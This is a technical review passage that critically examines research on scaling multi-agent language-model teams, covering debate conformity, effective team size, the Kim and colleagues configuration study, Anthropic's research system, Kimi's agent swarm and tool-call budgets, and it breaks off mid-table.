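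The researchers attribute the ceiling to conformity. If an agent who disagrees with the team's most common answer has a fixed chance of adopting it each time it sees a colleague who holds it, disagreement shrinks by the same factor in every round, however large the team is. The number of colleagues each agent sees and the number of rounds then matter only through their product. This roughly held on GSM-Hard, where teams of ten reached nearly the same level of agreement, between 0.66 and 0.69, whether each agent saw two colleagues for six rounds or four colleagues for three. On MMLU-Hard, a set of four-choice questions, agreement was between 0.84 and 0.97 in every arrangement, so it is a much weaker test of the prediction.

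Conformity sometimes helps. On GSM-Hard, debating agents switched from a wrong answer to a right one about 18 times as often as the reverse. But no voting rule can correct a unanimous error, and on GPQA, teams of 30 debaters were unanimous and wrong on 48% of the questions, compared with 35% for self-correction and 11% for noise.

The controls are the most useful part of the paper. A single agent solved 10.0% of GSM-Hard, a team of 30 debaters solved 26.4%, and 30 self-correcting agents solved 28.2%. Voting on the first answers was no better with 30 agents than with 2. The gain therefore came from looking at the problem again, and seeing other agents' answers added nothing detectable. Debate and self-correction were within two points of each other on all three benchmarks, but debate used roughly 9 to 13 times as many prompt tokens because every agent had to read the answers of 29 others.

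The same comparison shows that effective team size is only loosely connected to accuracy. The self-correcting team had more than three times the effective size of the debating team, but the difference in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance.

### Testing the law

Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted their formula to 44 combinations of model, benchmark and condition. R², the share of variation the curve accounts for, was at least 0.97 each time, with a median of 0.999. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they fitted efficiency, N_eff divided by N. If N_eff stays between 1 and 2, efficiency has to fall roughly as 1/N, and any curve that does the same will fit well. If the formula gave half the true effective size for the 30-agent debating team but was exactly right for every smaller team, its R² would still be about 0.99.

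The way they measured N_eff adds to the problem. They mainly used the entropy of a team's answers, which in effect counts the different answers and gives rare ones less weight. On a four-choice question, this count can't exceed four, even for thirty agents guessing independently at random, so the measure guarantees a ceiling on multiple-choice questions. It also treats agreement on the right answer as redundancy, so a model that was always right would have an effective team size of 1. The measured ceiling was lower for the larger Qwen2.5-32B than for the 7B version (1.3 against 1.75 when debating GSM-Hard), but some of that drop may be because the larger model is right more often.

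On GSM-Hard the bias goes the other way, because a team can give many different wrong numbers, and the measure counts these as diversity. When the researchers instead checked whether agents were right or wrong on the same problems, every condition on GSM-Hard had a hard ceiling, with c between 0.70 and 0.88.

Forecasts of larger teams are better evidence. The researchers fitted the law and three rival formulas to teams of 2, 3 and 5 agents, and used each to predict the effective size of larger teams, up to 30 agents. The average errors were:

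| Formula | Fitted constants | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B | Teams mixing all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ringelmann law | 2 | 5.5% | 11.9% | 5.8% | 27.4% |
| Constant correlation (β = 0) | 1 | 8.3% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 27.4% |
| Power law | 3 | 32.2% | 40.8% | 31.6% | 38.5% |
| Logistic curve | 3 | 73.4% | 69.7% | 68.8% | 80.6% |

The law easily beats the power law and the logistic curve, but those had three constants fitted to only three team sizes, so they were likely to extrapolate poorly. The constant-correlation model is a stronger competitor. With a single constant, it comes close to the full law and falls behind mainly when β is above 0.2. Most of the forecasting success therefore comes from the standard correction for correlated samples and the finding that the correlation often changes little as a team grows.

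That is still a real result, and a pilot with five agents could save someone from paying for 30. But users have to measure the constants again for each model, because c for debate on GSM-Hard ranged from 0.38 for Ministral-8B to 0.95 for Gemini Flash-Lite. The researchers also advise a new pilot for teams of more than 30. The arithmetic in their instructions is worth checking, because the worked example lists an efficiency of 0.93 for two debating agents, while its constants give 0.64.

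Bertalanič and Fortuna also contradict themselves about independent agents. They write that independent samples have zero correlation by construction, so N_eff equals N, and that communication introduces correlation. Yet when they fit the law to the agents' first answers, given before any communication, they find a hard ceiling with c = 0.93 on MMLU-Hard and a sublinear curve on GSM-Hard, where 30 independent agents are equivalent to about 4.7.

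The two statements use different meanings of correlation. Separate samples from a model are independent on any one question but correlated across a benchmark, because the same questions are hard for the model each time. The fits describe the correlation across the benchmark, so communication can't be its only source. On MMLU-Hard, agreement was about 0.97 before the debate and 0.94 after it. But debate does seem to add some conformity. The correlation that remained after adjusting for each MMLU-Hard question's difficulty in the first round was 0.74 for debate, 0.33 for self-correction and 0.04 for noise.

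### One model or several

If shared errors limit a team, using agents that make different errors should help. When Bertalanič and Fortuna divided teams equally among Qwen, Llama and Ministral models, the fitted ceiling for debate on GSM-Hard rose from 1.7 to 2.9 effective agents.

In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested this more broadly, with teams of 2 to 16 agents on seven question-answering benchmarks. They used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and varied the models in a team, the personas in the agents' prompts ("You are an expert mathematician"), or both. Sixteen identical agents averaged 65.3% accuracy by voting, while two agents with different models and personas averaged 67.7%. Teams of identical agents stopped improving at about four members, and diverse teams at about eight.

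Different models helped more than different personas. Across all team sizes, the best accuracy of voting teams was 65.5% without diversity, 66.0% with personas alone, 71.5% with mixed models and 76.9% with both. To explain this, Yang, Qu and colleagues estimated the number of "effective channels" in a team from how similar its members' written reasoning was. On one benchmark, ARC, the estimate rose from 1.20 for identical agents to 1.52 for fully diverse ones, and accuracy rose from 81.3% to 87.5%. But the estimate also counts new kinds of mistakes as diversity, and when debating agents received only different personas, it rose while accuracy fell slightly.

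The comparison of 2 agents with 16 is less striking than it looks, because the figure for identical agents is an average over three teams, one per model. A mixed team can beat that average without beating the best of the three. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) shows why the comparison with the best matters. On 10,000 MMLU questions, a method that accounts for agents copying or echoing each other raised accuracy from 67.4% under majority voting to 74.8%, but the best agent alone, which the researchers had picked using separate questions, was more accurate still.

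In teams that share one model, accuracy may decline as agents are added, rather than just level off. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) had one to eight agents take turns in a conversation for three rounds, each reading everything so far. The first agent then wrote the final answer. Total token use grew with the square of the number of agents. With models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, adding agents never reliably improved accuracy. With models of 70 or 72 billion parameters, accuracy rose to a peak and then fell as the team grew. In logical reasoning, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy was 27 percentage points lower with eight agents than with one.

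More agents also meant a longer conversation, and long inputs can themselves confuse a model. To control for this, the researchers padded every conversation to the same length with neutral filler text. Accuracy still followed an inverted U. With Qwen2.5-72B on abstract algebra, it was 60.8% with two agents, 72.5% with four and 64.7% with eight. The researchers concluded that the decline comes from coordination overhead, such as redundant information and conflicting lines of reasoning.

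The sample is too small to say much about the shape of that curve. Each point rests on 17 questions asked three times, or 51 answers, so the rise from two agents to four is a difference of six answers, and the later fall is a difference of four answers. Li, Gu and colleagues also claim the inverted U only for systems in which at least two team sizes match or beat a single agent. If accuracy were flat, chance would usually put the highest of eight points somewhere in the middle, and many flat curves would meet that condition. The 27-point drop, which is 14 answers out of 51, is harder to explain by chance.

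The two studies' results are compatible because their teams combine answers differently. In a vote, the other agents can outvote a confused one, but in a shared conversation, every later speaker reads its mistake, and so does the agent that writes the final answer. The studies' findings on personas also agree. When Li, Gu and colleagues removed the personality, beliefs and expertise they had given each agent, accuracy changed but the general pattern remained.

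Apart from the web-browsing agent, these teams answered questions without tools, and most ran on small models. A search or a test run gives the model new information, so agents that look in different places may make less similar mistakes. Bertalanič and Fortuna expect tools to lower the correlation but did not test this. Yang, Qu and colleagues list tools as a source of diversity, although their main experiments varied only models and personas.

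## The 260-configuration comparison of single agents and teams

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google and MIT, is the broadest comparison so far of teams that use tools. Most of the voting and debating teams did not use tools. The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team on work such as web research and financial analysis. Its first version covered 180 configurations, each a combination of one model, one benchmark and one way of organizing the agents, and an April 2026 revision covers 260. Depending on the task, teams performed from 81% better to 70% worse than a single agent. The number of agents had no effect distinguishable from zero.

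### The five arrangements

The main experiments used nine models from three families: OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. All are from 2025 and well behind today's best models. The table shows how the researchers organized the models and the average results on the four benchmarks in the first version. A turn is one exchange in which an agent reasons and gets a response.

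| Arrangement | How it works | Turns per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent takes up to 10 steps | 7.2 | 46.6% |
| Independent | Three agents work without communicating, and the system combines their results at the end | 11.4 | 37.0% |
| Decentralized | Three agents discuss the task over three rounds, with up to three steps each per round | 26.1 | 47.7% |
| Centralized | An orchestrator directs three subagents for up to five rounds, with up to three steps each per round | 27.7 | 46.3% |
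| Hybrid | As centralized, but the subagents also have some direct contact | 44.3 | 45.2% |

Every arrangement had the same tools and task prompts. The researchers also aimed to give each the same number of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per attempt on average, so that a team could not do better just by using more. If the totals were exactly equal, the hybrid team had about 108 tokens, or some 80 words, for each of its 44 turns, while the single agent had 667 tokens per turn.

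Judging by other figures in the paper, token use was probably not matched exactly. Single agents achieved about three times as many successes per token as centralized teams, although the two solved nearly the same share of tasks, so the centralized teams must have used about three times as many tokens. By the same arithmetic, hybrid teams used nearly five times as many as single agents. Perhaps the reasoning tokens matched and the messages between agents were extra. The step limits also favored teams, since the subagents of a centralized team could take 45 steps in total. Teams that only tied with a single agent therefore probably cost more to run, and some of the gains teams made elsewhere may come from doing more work.

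### Financial analysis and Minecraft

The next table gives the average over models for each of the six benchmarks. The last two are the revision's additions.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 50 questions for an entry-level analyst | 35% | 63% (centralized) | 55% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 100 questions that require searching many web pages | 32% | 35% (decentralized) | 21% (independent) |
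| WorkBench | 100 office jobs, such as managing email and calendars | 63% | 66% (decentralized) | 56% (independent) |
| PlanCraft | 100 crafting problems in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (independent) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 software issues | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench | 20 command-line tasks | 34% | 35% (independent) | 28% (centralized) |

The paper's headline figures are relative changes. Centralized teams raised the score on financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, an improvement of 80.8%, while independent teams lowered the PlanCraft score from 56.8% to 17.0%, a decline of 70.0%. On the other four benchmarks, the best team was within about four percentage points of a single agent.

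Kim and colleagues attribute the two extremes to how easily the work divides. In financial analysis, one agent can study revenue while another looks at costs and a third compares competitors. In PlanCraft, each crafting step changes the inventory that the next step depends on, so the agents can do little in parallel and use part of their budget reporting changes to each other.

This is plausible, but the researchers had no good advance measure of how well a task divides. They gave each benchmark a complexity score from 0 to 1 and estimated that teams stop helping at about 0.40. But the score doesn't separate Finance Agent, where teams gained most (0.407), from PlanCraft, where they lost most (0.419). It also couldn't serve as a forecast, because it is based partly on how badly teams did on each benchmark.

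### The effect of the number of agents

To separate the influences on success, Kim and colleagues fitted a regression, an equation that predicts a configuration's success rate by adding up weighted contributions from its measured properties. These include the model's general capability, the number of tools, the score a single agent gets and the number of agents. Others describe how the team behaved, such as how many messages it sent per turn. Some terms multiply two properties together, which lets the effect of one depend on the other. In outline, the equation is

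success rate = b₀ + b₁ log(1 + n) + b₂ S + b₃ S log(1 + n) + 16 other terms

where n is the number of agents and S is the single-agent score. The researchers rescaled the properties so that one unit is one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation.

In the revised fit, b₁, the coefficient on the logarithm of agent count, is 0.040, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155. For a configuration that is average in other respects, a typical increase in team size goes with about four more percentage points of success, but the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about seven points to a gain of about fifteen. This coefficient is the study's most direct evidence on whether results follow a law in the number of agents, and it shows no sign of one.

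These results don't rule out an effect of team size. The main experiments used only one, three or four agents, and the size of a team was tied to its arrangement, because only teams with an orchestrator had a fourth member. The equation also estimates the effect of extra agents while holding the team's overhead and efficiency constant, but adding an agent to a real team changes both.

Efficiency is also a problematic predictor because Kim and colleagues define it as the success rate divided by the relative number of turns, so it is partly calculated from the outcome it is used to predict. To forecast success on a new task, someone would have to either run the teams first, which would leave little to forecast, or use the average values for each arrangement.

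The equation's fit also got worse as the data grew. The researchers tested it by cross-validation. They fitted it to four fifths of the configurations, predicted the rest, and repeated this until they had predicted every configuration once. In the first version, the predictions accounted for 51.3% of the variation in success (an R² of 0.513). With the two added benchmarks, that fell by more than a quarter, to 37.3%. It was 41.3% with a capability measure closer to agents' actual work. By contrast, adding new kinds of text to a pretraining law mostly shifted the curve by a constant.

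An earlier version also reported an R² of 0.89 for predicting results on a benchmark excluded from the fit. This was hard to believe, because results on a new kind of task should be harder to predict than results for another configuration on a familiar task. The revision instead states that absolute success rates on a new benchmark are difficult to predict without constants specific to that benchmark.

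### Saturation at 45%

The study's best-known finding is capability saturation. Once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks, adding more agents brings little benefit or does harm. The threshold comes from the regression, where the effect of adding agents depends on b₁ + b₃S, which is zero when S = −b₁/b₃. In the first version, b₁ was 0.063 and b₃ was −0.408, so the crossing point was 0.15 standard deviations above the average single-agent score. That average was 46.6%, so the threshold should be a little higher than 45%. More importantly, the revised interval for b₁ runs from below zero to well above it, and the crossing point moves with b₁, so the data can only place the threshold somewhere around half.

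Individual results give the idea some support. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 nano solved 5% of the issues alone and between 25% and 35% in teams, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 70% alone and between 45% and 60% in teams. But each of those scores comes from only 20 tasks, and chance alone would produce some of the pattern. If a model's solo score is low by chance, teams will seem to help it, and if the score is high by chance, they will seem to hurt it. A low single-agent score also doesn't mean a team will help much. Single agents scored well below the threshold on BrowseComp-Plus and Terminal-Bench, but the best teams gained only about three points and one point, respectively.

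The revision applies two stricter statistical checks. The first accounts for the 260 configurations coming from only six benchmarks. Configurations on the same benchmark share features such as its set of tools, so the data contain at most six independent observations about tools. The second, the Holm–Bonferroni correction, requires stronger evidence because the researchers tested 19 effects at once, and about one would be expected to look significant by chance. The p-values in the table are the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if there were none. By convention, an effect is considered significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

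| Effect | p-value, uncorrected | p-value, allowing for six benchmarks | Passes the correction for 19 tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-agent score | 0.001 | 0.004 | Yes |
| Error amplification × single-agent score | 0.022 | 0.030 | No |
| Number of tools | below 0.001 | 0.172 | Yes |
| Efficiency × number of tools | 0.002 | 0.205 | Yes |
| Model capability | 0.008 | 0.059 | No |
| Single-agent score × number of agents | 0.004 | 0.105 | No |

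Only the single-agent score passes both checks. Kim and colleagues conclude that saturation is their most robust effect and cite p-values of 0.004 and 0.018, but in their tables those values belong to the single-agent score alone. Its coefficient was positive in the first version, which means only that configurations tend to succeed on tasks where a single agent does well. Saturation concerns the product of single-agent score and number of agents, shown in the last row of the table, and that effect fails both checks. The "tool-coordination trade-off", the finding that team performance suffers most on tasks with many tools, is based on the product of efficiency and number of tools, which fails the six-benchmark check by a wide margin.

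Xin Liu, one of the researchers, does not expect better models to steadily make teams pointless, which would happen if saturation depended only on the single-agent score. Liu told VentureBeat that companies should invest in both single agents and teams, because teams remain worthwhile on work that divides naturally, such as the financial questions. Liu's view fits the results by benchmark better than a fixed threshold does.

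### More agents, more turns

The study does contain one power law in the number of agents, but it describes cost. Kim and colleagues found that the total number of turns, T, follows

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

with a 95% interval for the exponent from 1.685 to 1.763 and an R² of 0.974. For large teams, doubling the number of agents would multiply the turns by about 3.3. Since the budget is fixed, the researchers infer that each agent's share becomes too thin to reason with beyond three or four agents, and they call this a hard resource ceiling.

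The fit is less impressive than its R² makes it look, because it uses averages for a handful of arrangements of one to four agents. How the agents communicate matters as much as how many there are. Three independent agents took 11.4 turns, while three agents in discussion took 26.1. The second figure is close to the harness's limit of 27 steps (three agents, three rounds, three steps each), so the exponent partly reflects limits that the researchers chose and would probably change if those limits did.

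The paper's extrapolations are also inconsistent. For six agents, the formula gives 69 turns, but the paper forecasts between 12.8 and 20.1 turns for that size, and then separately forecasts roughly 85 to 130 for a centralized team.

A smaller experiment tested teams of up to nine agents with two Gemini models. Teams using Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and got worse with more. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, decentralized teams peaked at a smaller size, and centralized teams gained little beyond five agents. These peaks are evidence against both unlimited gains from adding agents and a hard ceiling at three or four.

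Kim and colleagues fitted a log-linear relation to success as well, with the number of messages per turn, c, as the input:

success rate = 0.73 + 0.28 ln(c)

The logarithmic fit of score to messages per turn has an R² of 0.68. It predicts the average score of centralized teams, which sent 0.39 messages per turn, almost exactly. It predicts that hybrid teams, which sent 0.24 messages per turn, would solve 33% of tasks, but they solved 45%. It can't predict a score for independent teams because they send no messages and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

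### Error amplification

The paper reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. Independent teams failed on 63% of the tasks, 1.2 times the single-agent rate of 53%, and centralized teams failed about as often as single agents. Readers could easily mistake the 17.2 figure for a ratio of these task failure rates, because Kim and colleagues define error amplification as a ratio of failure probabilities, but 17 times 53% would be more than 100%.

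The revision describes the larger figures as "trace-level", meaning that they count errors in the record of what the agents wrote and did. These errors may not affect the result, because an orchestrator or another agent may catch them. The researchers also compared rates of factual error, using checks designed for each benchmark. On average, teams whose members checked one another's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, and independent teams made 4.6% more. A centralized team can therefore have several times as many errors in its trace as a single agent, but fewer factual errors and about the same number of failed tasks.

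In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a post on Google's research blog, Kim and Liu (2026) present the 17.2 and 4.4 under the heading of architecture as a safety feature and write that errors in independent teams "cascaded unchecked". Agents that never communicate cannot pass errors to one another, but they can make the same mistakes, as copies of one model often do, and hand them to a final step that does not check them. It makes sense to have someone check the work, but the gain in completed tasks is much smaller than the ratio of 17.2 to 4.4 implies. On Terminal-Bench, the independent teams did slightly better than the others.

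### Choosing an arrangement

The most practical claim is that the equation picks the best of the five arrangements 87% of the time, compared with 20% for picking at random and 54% for a model that considers only capability. Kim and Liu describe the 87% as accuracy on "unseen tasks", but the revised paper makes clear that the held-out configurations came from the same benchmarks as the fitted ones, which is a narrower test. For example, the equation might choose an arrangement for GPT-5 on financial analysis after being fitted to other models' results on financial analysis. A simple rule could also make that choice, by picking whichever arrangement had worked best for those other models, and it would be a harder baseline to beat than a random pick.

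The 87% figure also applies only to choosing among five arrangements. It does not mean the equation can predict how often the chosen team will succeed or how many members it should have.

Kim and colleagues tried a harder test with three newer models, although only on BrowseComp-Plus. All three have the same score, 75, on the capability index that the equation uses, so it makes identical predictions for them:

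| Arrangement | Predicted for all three | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 52% | 45% | 36% | 34% |
| Independent | 41% | 35% | 40% | 36% |
| Decentralized | 50% | 48% | 50% | 40% |
| Centralized | 48% | 48% | 44% | 48% |
| Hybrid | 56% | 39% | 44% | 40% |

The equation always predicts that the hybrid team will do best, but it never did. The equation ranks the single agent second, but the single agent came last with both Gemini models. The average error was 7.7 percentage points, or 6.1 for the teams alone, which the researchers describe as reasonably calibrated. Guessing 45% for all fifteen results would have given an average error of only 5.1 points.

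The researchers also checked whether five of their general findings held for each new model, and 11 of the 15 checks succeeded, including saturation. GPT-5.2, which had the best solo score, gained three points from its best team, while the two Gemini models gained 14 each. But these gains are for the best of four teams, and on 100 tasks the highest-scoring of four equally good teams would typically beat their true average by about five points by luck alone. GPT-5.2's gain could therefore easily be luck, but the Gemini gains probably are not. The Gemini gains are also larger than the older models' average gain on the same benchmark, so newer models have not made teams obsolete there.

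### Small budgets and untrained teams

A Stanford group also found that a single agent was nearly always best or tied for best when teams had the same compute, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The group compared the single agent with five kinds of team, using four models and two benchmarks of multi-step reasoning. Its theoretical argument assumes that the agent makes perfect use of everything in its context, but real models struggle with long contexts.

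The experiments by Kim and colleagues involved few long contexts. With 4,800 reasoning tokens and ten steps, a single agent rarely has enough material to benefit from dividing it among several agents. A small budget also makes coordination look less efficient, because messages that would use a small share of a long project's tokens use much of a short one's. The results apply best to small jobs, and web research systems now run on budgets many times larger.

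The models also had no training in working together. The researchers used them as released and kept the prompts identical across arrangements. This makes the comparison fair, but an orchestrator may need different instructions from an agent working alone, and the researchers acknowledge that tuned prompts could change the scaling. Results for mixed teams show how sensitive such comparisons can be. In an earlier version of the paper, a centralized team with a weaker Claude model directing stronger ones scored 42% on BrowseComp-Plus, compared with 32% for a team using only the stronger model. In the revision, the mixed team still scores 42%, but the uniformly strong team scores 43%, so the mixed team no longer has its 31% relative advantage.

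## Web research agents: more agents, more tokens or more tool calls

Teams of agents have had their best results in web research, where agents can look for different facts at the same time. Their searches bring in new information, which copies of one model can't get by voting or debating. But switching from a single agent to a team usually increases three inputs at once: the number of agents, the tokens they use, and the tool calls they make to search and open pages. If results follow a scaling law in the number of agents, adding agents should help even when tokens and tool calls stay the same.

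### Anthropic's research system

The best-known result comes from Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025), which describes Claude's Research feature. A lead agent plans the work and gives separate questions to subagents. Each subagent searches the web in its own context window (the text a model can process at once) and sends back its findings. The lead agent then decides whether to start more subagents, and a final agent adds the citations.

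On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. Both models are now long out of date. The gain is relative, and Anthropic did not give the underlying scores. If they were percentages, the single agent must have scored less than 53%, which left plenty of room for improvement. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the question and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. Few jobs are better suited to a team, because the lookups don't depend on each other and the results are easy to combine.

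The team also cost more. In Anthropic's data, agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. A team therefore uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, although these are averages over ordinary use and the ratio on the internal test may have been different. To see what the team itself contributed, one would need a third run, in which a single agent gets the team's budget. The gain then splits into two parts:

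gain = (S₄ − S₁) + (T₄ − S₄)

Here S₁ is a single agent's score on its usual token budget, S₄ is its score on four times that budget, and T₄ is a team's score on the same larger budget. The first bracket is the effect of more tokens, and the second is the effect of teamwork at equal tokens. Anthropic's 90.2% figure compares T₄ with S₁, so it does not separate the two effects.

In its post, Anthropic writes that multi-agent systems "work mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the ..." It bases this on an analysis of scores on BrowseComp, which tests how well agents find obscure information on the web. Token use alone explained 80% of the variance in scores. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%.

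### Why explained variance is not an effect

The 80% figure measures how closely scores and token use varied together in the runs that Anthropic analyzed, not how much of an agent's success is due to tokens, and it depends heavily on which runs were included. Suppose that each doubling of the tokens adds 5 points to the score, and that everything else that differs between runs gives the scores a standard deviation of 5 points. An experimenter who tries two budgets, one double the other, will find that tokens explain 20% of the variance. One who tries six budgets, each double the one before, will find that tokens explain 74%, even though the effect of doubling the tokens is the same in both experiments.

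A high share also does not show that extra tokens caused the higher scores. A better model may search for longer because it can still think of places to look, so its ability raises both its token use and its score. Hard questions push the correlation the other way, since an agent can use many tokens on one and still fail. Anthropic's three factors also do not include the number of agents. If larger teams nearly always used more tokens, any benefit from adding agents would appear in the analysis as a benefit from tokens, and no statistical adjustment could fully separate the two. An experimenter would have to vary them independently, for instance by giving one agent and five agents the same total number of tokens.

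In one comparison that is closer to an experiment, Anthropic reports that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did. This makes it harder to find a lasting law relating performance to tokens, because each new model changes how well agents perform with a given number of tokens.

When Kim and colleagues tried to hold reasoning tokens equal, the best kind of team gained only about three points on similar web-research questions. This doesn't conflict with Anthropic's 90% gain, because Kim and colleagues used far smaller budgets. But the difference between the two gains is about what one would expect if most of the benefit of a research team came from its larger budget.

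### Kimi's agent swarm

Anthropic steered its lead agent with written instructions, which took some trial and error. The company admitted that early versions started 50 subagents for simple queries, as quoted in the blog post *Anthropic* (Willison, 2025). The Chinese company Moonshot instead trained a model to manage a team of agents. In the resulting system, Agent Swarm, the model itself breaks a task into parts and runs them at the same time (Kimi Team, 2026, *Kimi K2.5*).

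The training method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many tasks and its developers adjust it toward whatever earned a high reward. They train only the orchestrator and keep the subagents fixed, because if both were changing and a run failed, it would be hard to know whether the orchestrator had divided the work badly or a subagent had searched badly. The reward has three parts. The first is for the quality of the final answer. The second is for running subagents in parallel, since an untrained orchestrator tends to do everything itself, one step at a time. The third is for subtasks that subagents finish, which stops the orchestrator from earning the parallelism reward by starting subagents with nothing useful to do.

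Moonshot counts parallel time in "critical steps", a relative of the critical path, which is the longest sequence of steps that must follow one another. At each stage of a run, the count includes the orchestrator's own steps and those of the slowest subagent:

critical steps = sum over stages of (orchestrator's steps + slowest subagent's steps)

Suppose the orchestrator takes 2 steps and its three subagents take 10, 12 and 40. The run has 64 steps in total and 42 critical steps, which are the orchestrator's 2 plus the longest subagent's 40. Dividing the same work into 20, 21 and 21 steps leaves the total at 64 but cuts the critical steps to 23. The measure therefore rewards the orchestrator for dividing work well, and a survey of the field, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), credits it with separating real parallel progress from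 padding. But critical steps can greatly understate the total work. If the orchestrator gave each of the evenly divided subtasks to two subagents, the total would rise to 126 steps and the critical steps would still be 23.

According to Kimi's launch page, the K2.5 swarm can use up to 100 subagents and make up to 1,500 tool calls, and it finishes as much as 4.5 times faster than a single agent. Its successor, K2.6, raised the limits to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps, according to the survey on orchestration traces. These limits on agents, calls and steps describe what the software will run and are not evidence of scaling. A K2.5 swarm with all 100 subagents running could average at most 15 tool calls per subagent.

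The speed figure allows a rough estimate of when adding agents would stop helping. Under Amdahl's law, if all 100 subagents had been busy in the run that was 4.5 times faster, about 21% of the work must have been impossible to divide. Three hundred subagents would then make the run 4.6 times faster, and no number of subagents could make it 5 times faster. Moonshot may have used far fewer than 100 in that run, in which case the limit would be higher. Running more subagents at once also doesn't always save more time. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of models as orchestrators, measures the average number of subagents running at once and the speedup over doing the same work in sequence. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer.

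Two web-research benchmarks show what the swarm adds to the score: BrowseComp and WideSearch, where the agent fills in a large table of facts. Kimi Team reports these results for K2.5:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Single agent that clears its context | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 74.9% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch | 72.7% | not reported | 79.0% |

On BrowseComp, the swarm scores almost 18 points higher than the ordinary single agent but only 3.5 points higher than the single agent in the middle column. That agent uses a simple method called "discard-all", which throws away its earlier searches when its context fills up so that it can keep working. A single agent can therefore get four fifths of the swarm's improvement just by clearing its context when it is full.

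The WideSearch comparison may have the same problem. In evaluation notes reproduced by the model-hosting company DeepInfra, Moonshot says that it used discard-all on BrowseComp but no context management on the other search benchmarks, and that it counted any task that exceeded the context limit as a failure. Filling in a large table tends to overflow a context window, so some of the swarm's 6.3-point gain could come from single-agent runs that were cut off. The notes do not give enough detail to estimate how much.

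The step limits did not keep compute equal across the setups. *Kimi K2.5*, a guide to the model by the software company Morph, lists the swarm's limits on BrowseComp as 15 steps for the main agent and 100 for each subagent, so ten subagents could take 1,000 steps between them. A single agent that clears its context also uses more tokens than one that stops when the window is full. The middle column therefore doesn't compare systems at equal token use, but it does show how much the result depends on the baseline.

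We don't yet know whether training changes the shape of the curve, for example by moving the team size at which scores stop improving, or only raises scores by the same amount at every size. To find out, Moonshot would need scores for perhaps 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 subagents, before and after training. The table has one score with the swarm and one or two without it, which is too few to show the curve's shape. The training method gives some reason to expect the shape to change, since an orchestrator that falls back on working alone gains nothing from a higher limit on subagents, while a trained one can at least use the extra subagents.

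### Tool calls as a separate input

Tool calls and tokens usually increase together, but longer reasoning uses only the information an agent already has, while another search may add something new. The agent also has to read the search result and may have to pay the search provider. Tool calls also make agents harder to count. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) noted that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with clear requests and results, and have trouble when they must deal with one another as long-lived peers. A research subagent is close to being a tool in this sense. If a lead agent starts five subagents and each makes 20 searches, the lead has made five tool calls and the whole team has made 105.

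*MiroThinker* (2025) describes a single agent designed to make up to 600 tool calls on one task. The researchers call this "interactive scaling" and treat it as a third way to improve an agent, alongside a larger model and a longer context. After they trained a 30-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, it interacted with its tools much more often and in longer sequences, and its scores rose on every benchmark shown. A larger model in the family scored 81.9% on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, 6.2 points above the previous best open model.

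The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of calls, because the training could also have made each call more useful. A model that has learned to write good search queries and recognize a promising page would do better with the same number of calls. To separate the two effects, the experiment would need to run the trained model under several limits, such as 50, 100, 200 and 400 calls, and report the score and the number of calls actually made at each.

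In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), Google researchers gave web-search agents explicit limits on tool calls and then raised them, but the agents soon stopped improving. The researchers attribute this to a lack of "budget awareness". If an agent doesn't know how many searches it has left, it has no reason to try a second line of inquiry before answering when 80 remain, and it may waste its searches when only two remain.

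The Budget Tracker is a small add-on that continually shows the agent how much of its budget remains. With it, agents made better use of larger budgets. A more elaborate version, BATS, also uses the remaining budget to decide how to plan and when to check an answer. The original agents' performance ceiling was therefore partly due to the harness. A curve fitted to those agents would have predicted little improvement from a larger budget, even though a few added lines of text could make that budget useful.

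The same researchers put tokens and tool calls on one scale by converting both to a cost. In its simplest form, such a measure would be

cost = tokens × price per token + tool calls × price per call

The combined cost of tokens and searches is a better input for a scaling law than either count alone, because a method can't look cheap by replacing tokens with searches or the reverse. But prices change. If the price of tokens fell tenfold and search fees stayed the same, the cheapest mix of thinking and searching would be different, and so would the fitted curve.

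*FS-Researcher* (2026) supplies a small curve for work of this kind. Its agents save what they find to files, which lets the collected material outgrow any context window, and then write a report from them. The researchers varied the number of rounds of collection and averaged the results over ten questions from DeepResearch Bench, a benchmark for research reports:

| Rounds | Sources collected | Citations in the report | Overall score |
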